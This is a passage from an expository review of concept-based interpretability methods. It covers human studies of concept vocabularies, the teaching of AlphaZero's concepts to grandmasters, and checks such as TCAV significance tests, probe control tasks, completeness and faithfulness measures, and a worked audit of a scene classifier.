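Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap won't close. Small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically, and people can't explain why. The three researchers also expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, because people don't yet know how to do what such a machine does. AlphaZero is again an example, since its evaluation moved away from the human-designed formula for material as it kept training. But grandmasters later learned some of its concepts, which shows that people can close part of the gap. Neither the proponents of convergence nor Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim fully account for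 this.

Convergence would not settle how fine-grained the concepts should be either. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A list of concepts that includes "car" but no specific cars would therefore suit only the smaller ones.

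Agreement between models also doesn't show that people would understand a word the same way. The word "lack" shortened answers from both Gemma and Gemini, but the two models come from the same company and may share training data. Giving human writers the same instruction would test whether people also understand "lack" this way.

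## How people use, name and learn concepts

Even an explanation with the right concepts is of little use to a reader who doesn't recognise them. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied how 125 Mechanical Turk workers coped with concept lists of different lengths. Each worker saw photographs of places such as shops, towns and homes, and marked which concepts on a list were present. The screen also showed explanations for four scene classes, each a weighted sum of the concepts, and the scores changed as the worker marked the list. The worker then guessed which class the network had predicted.

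Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. Each group had 25 people, except the 32-concept group, which had 50. The full set of ten photographs was too long and overwhelming with 32 concepts, so each person in that group saw only five.

| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's answer | Median time per photograph |
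|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% (SD 27.7) | 64.8% (SD 23.9) | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% (SD 28.5) | 63.2% (SD 26.9) | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% (SD 24.9) | 63.6% (SD 22.2) | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% (SD 30.2) | 11.6 seconds |

SD is the standard deviation, and the large values mean that results varied widely. If the SDs describe differences between workers, the drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is still more than twice its standard error. Hurrying may explain part of the drop, since the time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4. The longer lists may also have contained more obscure concepts, and the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

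Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gives the network's answer when every concept is marked correctly. They also counted the highest-scoring class as the worker's prediction, so every wrong prediction in the concept groups came from mistakes in marking the concepts. In ordinary use, the explanation would sometimes give the wrong class even if every concept were marked correctly. Despite this advantage, workers given eight concepts scored only 4.8 points higher than those given example images, with a standard error of about 8 points. The study therefore can't show which kind of explanation works better.

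In the second part, workers saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network's answer, and chose the one they preferred. Of these workers, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21% respectively), and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. Preferring shorter lists is reasonable, but there is little evidence for a limit of 32 in particular, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and the recognition task didn't include a longer list.

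The workers rated their machine-learning experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the recognition results to hold for experts too, but think that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list. Machine-learning experience probably doesn't help people recognise a lamp, but knowledge of the subject can matter a great deal. We therefore can't infer much from results for household objects about how well a radiologist would recognise 32 features of a knee.

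### Do people agree on names?

The workers had names to look for, but when a model learns its own concepts, two people may choose different names for the same concept.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, ran a study with 72 people. Their image classifier, LCBM, learns a small set of concepts without concept labels. Participants saw images that strongly activated a concept and described them in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern". In a second task, they looked for an intruder among five images, and in a third, they chose an image that belonged with four others. Half the questions were about LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind.

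Participants chose more similar names for LCBM's concepts. Their similarity score, computed with a language model that compares meanings, was up to 0.35 higher on a measure where identical names score 1. Participants were also up to 25% better at finding LCBM's intruders and up to 64% better at matching images.

People can agree on which image is the intruder and still give the concept the wrong name. In one of the study's examples, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so two people could pick the same image with different concepts in mind. Another LCBM concept groups animals and objects on dark backgrounds, and someone looking only at the animals could easily miss the background.

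The images that activate a concept most strongly can also suggest too narrow a name for it. De Santis and colleagues describe one concept as trucks, but it also activated on a photograph of a turtle. They treat this as the model's mistake, though the concept may be something broader that trucks and turtles share. A naming test based on such images can't show which explanation is right.

### Human names and machine names

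Steerling-8B is a language model that routes its predictions through concepts from Atlas, a library of more than 33,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Atlas was built. A language model tagged millions of passages of text. The researchers grouped the nearly 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, and had a language model name the remaining groups and merge near-duplicates.

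They then compared some of these names with names written by people. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ that were unusually common in its passages, ranked by

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 1% of a concept's passages but only 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100. Nine annotators looked at lists of high-lift words for 100 concepts, named each list they saw, and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They gave 55% of the lists they rated a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% a score of 1 or 2. All the annotators agreed about the words' coherence for only 53% of the concepts.

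In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fit the word lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

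People preferred the machine's names on average, so a name written by a person isn't automatically the standard that a machine's name should meet. But the comparison was uneven, because the language model wrote its names from tags that described the passages, while the annotators had only the word lists. Ratings based on word lists also can't show whether a name fits the passages or what Steerling computes. The study covered 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate every concept.

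The names in the third row of the table belong to different concepts, yet they scored close to the middle of the scale and only 0.78 points below the human names. Someone checking names by eye could easily accept one that is slightly wrong.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts without names

People can't name a concept they don't have, so human concepts may describe only part of what a strong chess model computes. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network encodes many human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers.

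In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human play and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, explains how the search works without human labels.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step $t$ of the continuation it preferred, $z_t^+$, and of a worse one, $z_t^-$. They then looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries that gives the preferred continuation a higher score throughout:

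$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The difference must also exceed a minimum, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

The researchers tested whether each resulting vector was useful for teaching a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

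The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from $k$ basic directions $u_i^h$ found in human games, and again from $k$ directions $u_i^a$ found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

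Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this score was positive for every $k$ they tried, meaning that AlphaZero's games described the concept better than human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. A positive score doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea, and they note that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece.

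Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
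| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts shows why names were hard to find. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreats to e3. That weakness later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. In another of the concept's puzzles, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics for long-term goals, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster still improved on this concept, from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

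Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The published paper reports stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because the new puzzles may have been easier, or the lessons may simply have encouraged players to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, although they think players this strong are less susceptible to the second. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the tested concepts.

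The experiment with the AI student did include such a comparison, and training on a concept's positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But training on the concept's positions also helped more on random test positions, so some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters. Their results are reasonable evidence that top players can learn to anticipate more of AlphaZero's moves from unnamed examples, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts behind those moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

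### Short lists and full ones

A fuller vocabulary leaves less out than a short list of familiar words, but it is harder to use. Online workers missed more concepts as the list grew. Even world champions found AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas difficult, and they still missed about half the puzzles after studying examples.

A large vocabulary can still produce a short explanation. Network Dissection, for example, gives each unit only one name. In the last training stage of their scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues limited their models to 32 of 33,732 named concepts at a time. This makes the explanation more manageable, but the reader then depends on how the method chooses those 32. The models could also use up to 128 of about 101,000 unnamed concepts, and a reader who looked only at the named ones would miss whatever these contributed.

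Shortening a list of concepts in the usual way can also remove one that matters only rarely. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, workers chose between explanations based on their length and how often they matched the network's answer. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies on band-aids in 1% of photographs. Leaving out "band-aid" would make the explanation wrong for only about 1% of predictions, so most readers would sensibly prefer the shorter list. But a hospital checking for shortcuts would need the longer list, or a way to look up "band-aid" directly.

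## Checks that keep an analyst's assumptions from deciding the result

An analyst must choose concepts before using them to explain a network, but can then test how much the result depends on that choice. The tests catch different mistakes, so a result that passes one may fail another.

### Random concepts

Kim and colleagues' significance test averages a concept's TCAV score over about 500 random sets of negative examples and compares that average with 0.5. The test catches concepts whose scores mostly reflect which negatives were drawn.

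The test is more lenient than it looks, because the concept images stay the same in every run. Suppose an analyst uses 30 random photographs as the "concept", computes each CAV as a difference of means, and works in a layer above which the network is linear. By chance, these 30 photographs push the class score slightly up or down compared with the average photograph. Let $d$ be the size of this push, measured in standard deviations. Each run compares it with the push from 30 new negatives and scores 1 if the negatives' push is smaller, and 0 otherwise. Over many runs the average score approaches

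$$\Phi(d)$$

the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If $d = 1$, the average is 0.84, which 500 runs easily distinguish from 0.5. Because $d$ itself follows a normal distribution, the average is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The test rejects only averages within about 0.05 of 0.5, so about 90% of these meaningless concepts would pass. The share would differ in a real network, but fixed concept images cause the same problem there.

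In a stricter version, the analyst runs the whole procedure on many sets of random photographs and accepts "striped" only if its result is more extreme than nearly all of the random results. Nicolson and colleagues do part of this by comparing concept scores with those of random CAVs instead of with a fixed 0.5. Even the stricter version catches only meaningless directions, so it would not catch the "striped" CAV from the horse example, which also encodes an outdoor setting.

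### Control tasks for probes

High probe accuracy can come from what the probe itself has learned rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to separate the two. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the control task gives every word a fixed random tag, so "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

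| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. In a second task, finding each word's head in the sentence, the same kind of probe did slightly better on arbitrary rules (93.0%) than on grammar (92.3%).

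*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which prompts a language model, reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

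The likely reason is that random tags depend on word identity, which a language model also encodes. A probe can do well on the control task because the layer makes words easy to tell apart, which is a property of the network. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

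Controls are still better than accuracy alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with a rival criterion on English, French and Spanish, found that the two largely agreed, and recommends using either one. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) continues the practice. But a control task tests the probe, not whether the labels were a good choice. The PropBank and FrameNet probes of BERT could both be highly selective and still point to different layers.

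### Shuffled labels and nonsense words

An analyst can test whether a concept bottleneck model relies on what its concepts mean by scrambling the concept labels and retraining. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 892 concepts. It gives each image another image's complete list of concept labels, so a train might get the labels of an apple. If the model depends on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to 1%, the level of guessing.

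Two of the models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, and both scored 1.0%. A third, which also models correlations between concepts, scored 5.0%. The fourth, a label-free bottleneck, learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores and passes them on as continuous numbers. It scored 65.3% with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the right ones, so its accuracy evidently doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

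Correcting the concepts revealed the same fault. On the ten-class version of the dataset, supplying the correct values for 50 of 143 concepts raised one yes-or-no model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

A similar test is to give the model a nonsense vocabulary and see how far its accuracy falls. On ImageNet100, accuracy barely fell for the linear bottlenecks built by Tapli and colleagues, but it fell by about 25 points after they added a non-linear step. That is an improvement, but accuracy with nonsense was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the repaired model could get much of its accuracy from concepts with no relevant meaning.

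Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to screen vocabularies before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that a vision-language model considers most similar to it, convert the similarities into probabilities $p_j$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j$$

A low value means a few concepts stand out, while equal probabilities give the maximum of 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for concepts written by GPT-3, 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On the CUB birds, it was 4.31 for the standard attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The small gap on CUB is probably due more to the vision-language model recognizing bird anatomy poorly than to a fault in the attributes. Analysts can use the score to detect a nonsensical list of concepts, but it is a poor way to choose between two sensible ones.

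A yes-or-no model is almost certain to pass the shuffling test, because with unrelated labels it has nothing to learn and predicts much the same concepts for every image. The same design trained on correct labels could still infer a bird's tail colour from its head. Detecting that error requires masking tests or the leakage measures described earlier.

### Completeness and faithfulness

Completeness is a property of the whole list of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

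$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct class and $v_c(x)$ the list of concept scores for input $x$. The function $g$ translates those scores back into activations, and $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations into an answer. The symbol $\sup_g$ means that the analyst uses the best translator available, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time and the concepts alone give 50%, then

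$$\eta = \frac{0.5 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.5$$

A low completeness score indicates that the list has left something out, but it doesn't measure how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case in which each concept is independently present half the time and the network's answer is whether an odd number of them are present. Leaving out one concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0, however many others the list contains.

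A high score is harder to interpret. The formula measures how often predictions made from the concepts are correct, not how often they match the network's. If both sets of predictions are 90% accurate but the errors fall on different photographs, completeness is 1 even though the predictions disagree on 20% of photographs. The translator is also a trained network, with two layers in the original experiments, so it may account for part of the score.

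In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested whether such measures can identify a good explanation. They studied the final layer of an image classifier, where the layer's own weights provide a perfect explanation. They then replaced each concept's importance with a random number, and finally randomised the concept directions too. The table shows how often each method's reconstruction gave the same class as the network.

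| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, with a trained translator | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE, which rebuilds the activations | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, their own | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The completeness measure rated a random explanation far above the perfect one. This test may be harsher than ordinary use, because Kumar and Ahuja gave each class its own concepts, while Yeh and colleagues designed the score for concepts that all classes share. The result is still a good reason to compute any completeness score on random concepts before trusting it.

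SURF has no trained translator. It combines the explanation as a reader would, by multiplying each concept's score by its importance and adding up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k$$

In this formula, $P(h;V_i)_k$ is how strongly the activations $h$ express concept $k$ of class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. SURF then calculates the error across the probabilities of all classes, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With random importances, the error was 0.862, although the top class was right 97.5% of the time.

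Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. The best was a sparse autoencoder, with an error of 0.195 and the right top class for 99.2% of images. Kumar and Ahuja set no threshold for faithfulness, and that error may be acceptable for some purposes. SURF also works only for the final layer, and it has the same form as that layer, which partly guarantees its success on the perfect explanation. It doesn't test whether concepts are named correctly, so swapping the labels "bed" and "sky" would leave the error unchanged.

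### Room for what has no name

An explanation can also reserve a place for whatever the vocabulary misses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, predict which class a network will choose. Their explanation computes a score for each class and picks the highest:

$$W_A^\top A(x) + V^\top U f(x)$$

The first term uses the concept labels $A(x)$. The second is a residual, in which $U$ condenses the activations $f(x)$ into a few unnamed features. They fit the concept term first and then hold it fixed, because otherwise the activations alone could reproduce the network and the concepts would contribute nothing.

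One study explained a scene classifier using 112 objects and parts from ADE20k. For distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes, an explanation using six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of the network's answers, close to the 97.7% matched by a new final layer trained on the same photographs. With 16 scene categories, the named concepts matched only 46.2% of the answers, while a new final layer could match 78.0%. The concepts recovered 99.0% of the "home or hotel" answers but none of the answers for seven other categories. Adding eight unnamed features was enough to complete the explanation, and the photographs that most strongly activated such features suggested missing concepts such as "bowling alleys".

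Like the pseudo-concepts discussed earlier, a residual does not correct the weights of the named concepts. The analyst learns how much the concept list leaves unexplained, but if "bed" is missing from the list, "lamp" keeps its false weight.

A bottleneck can also include structure that nobody has named. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* lets the model learn up to 200 unlabelled groups of images with similar concepts. One group on CUB contains blackbirds, a crow and a groove-billed ani, which belong to different families but are all black. When a user corrects one concept, the model re-estimates which group the bird belongs to and updates the other concepts. Five corrections raised species accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a plain yes-or-no model. CUB's labels probably inflate this result, since every bird of a species has the same labels and a few correct values can identify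 the species.

These groups affect the answer only through the named concepts. Other designs also pass unnamed values directly to the final layer, and Tapli and colleagues warn that a model can use these to bypass its concepts. Holding those values constant, as in the knee x-ray example, reveals any such bypass.

### Changing the concept and watching the output

The most direct check is to change the concept in the input. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way, using their captioned photographs and four networks that differed in how often their training captions were wrong. For cabs, accuracy stayed high without the captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption in every network. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions varied between networks, and the TCAV score for the picture rose and fell with it. This is good evidence for TCAV in an easy case, where the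 two concepts occupy separate parts of the image.

Yeh and colleagues tried the reverse and added concepts to film reviews. Their method had found four concepts in a network that judges whether a review is positive. They appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review, which moved the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 or 0.678, depending on the concept. The effects are large, but the experiment needed a control with five random phrases. A different concept from the one with the largest effect contributed most to completeness, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps more with mildly negative reviews.

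Deletion is harder to do well. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a grey patch may not remove a concept completely, may remove others with it, and produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself. They advise against deletion tests altogether. That advice is too strong when an analyst can make a realistic change, for example by photographing the same room with and without its lamp. When only crude edits are possible, the analyst can cover an equal area elsewhere in the image to see how much of the effect comes from the covering.

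### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to know what raises the "bedroom" score of an invented scene classifier. Unknown to the analyst, the score is

$$y = 2\,\text{bed} + \text{logo} - \text{brightness}$$

where "logo" is an estate agent's mark on some of the photographs. All quantities are standardised. Beds, lamps and pillows have the same correlations as in the earlier example, windows correlate with brightness at 0.5, and everything else is uncorrelated.

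The analyst collects 4,000 labelled photographs that resemble the network's training data, drops concepts that the activations barely predict, and sets half the photographs aside. The first vocabulary is "bed", "lamp" and "window". A colleague who hasn't seen it writes a rival list of "pillow", "lamp" and "window". Before running anything, they write down three claims: that things for sleeping raise the score, that lamps raise it, and that windows lower it. They agree that "bed" and "pillow" both count as things for sleeping. A claim will survive if its weight has the predicted sign with both lists and falls outside the range from −0.08 to 0.08, which nearly always contains the weights of shuffled labels.

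| Claim | First list | Rival list | After a realistic edit | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things for sleeping raise the score | bed: 2.00 | pillow: 1.33 | Falls without the bed, unchanged without pillows | Supported, for beds |
| Lamps raise the score | 0.00 | 0.56 | Unchanged | Dependent on the list |
| Windows lower the score | −0.50 | −0.50 | Unchanged at equal brightness | A correlation only |
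| Logos raise the score (added later) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Falls by 2.5 | Supported |

The claim about lamps fails, although it would easily have passed a shuffled-label test on the rival list alone. The first list explains 71% of the variation in the score and the rival list explains 51%, so in both cases something outside the list could explain the rest.

The analyst therefore fits a residual to each list and looks at the photographs where it is highest. With both lists, many of these photographs show the logo. With the rival list, many also show beds without pillows, which suggests that the lamp had a weight because "bed" was missing. The analyst adds the logo as a fourth claim and, because the first half of the photographs suggested it, tests it on the photographs set aside. If a fifth of the photographs have a logo, its standard deviation is 0.4, so with a weight of 1, removing a logo should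 lower the score by $1/0.4 = 2.5$, and the edit confirms this.

The window example shows why agreement between lists is not enough to validate a result. Neither list included "brightness", so both gave windows the same misleading weight. The analyst also overlooked the dim rooms among the residual photographs, so only the edit exposed the error. If the analyst had been unable to make the edit, the report should have called the window result a correlation that holds with both lists.

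### Are the rival list and the residual any use?

The rival list is also made by people, so agreement between the lists can't prove that a conclusion is independent of human categories. Two colleagues who grew up with the same kinds of bedroom will overlook many of the same things, as they did with brightness. Disagreement is more informative, because a different result from one reasonable rival is enough to show that the conclusion depends on the list. The rival should therefore differ in a way that could overturn the claim, and a list that shares nine of its ten concepts with the first hardly tests it. A more useful rival might come from another profession, divide things more finely, or use items from a sparse autoencoder.

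The other objection is that an unnamed residual explains nothing. That is true, and the residual becomes harmful when its accuracy is counted as part of the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja note that three of the seven methods they tested satisfy their own standard of completeness only by including residuals that they can't show to a user. But without a residual, an analyst is tempted to treat the named concepts as a full explanation. For the 16-category scene classifier, a useful report would state that the named concepts match 46.2% of the network's answers out of a possible 78.0%, and would list the contribution of the eight unnamed features separately. An analyst who then names one of those features "bowling alleys" is making a new guess, and should test it on images of bowling alleys that the analysis hasn't used.
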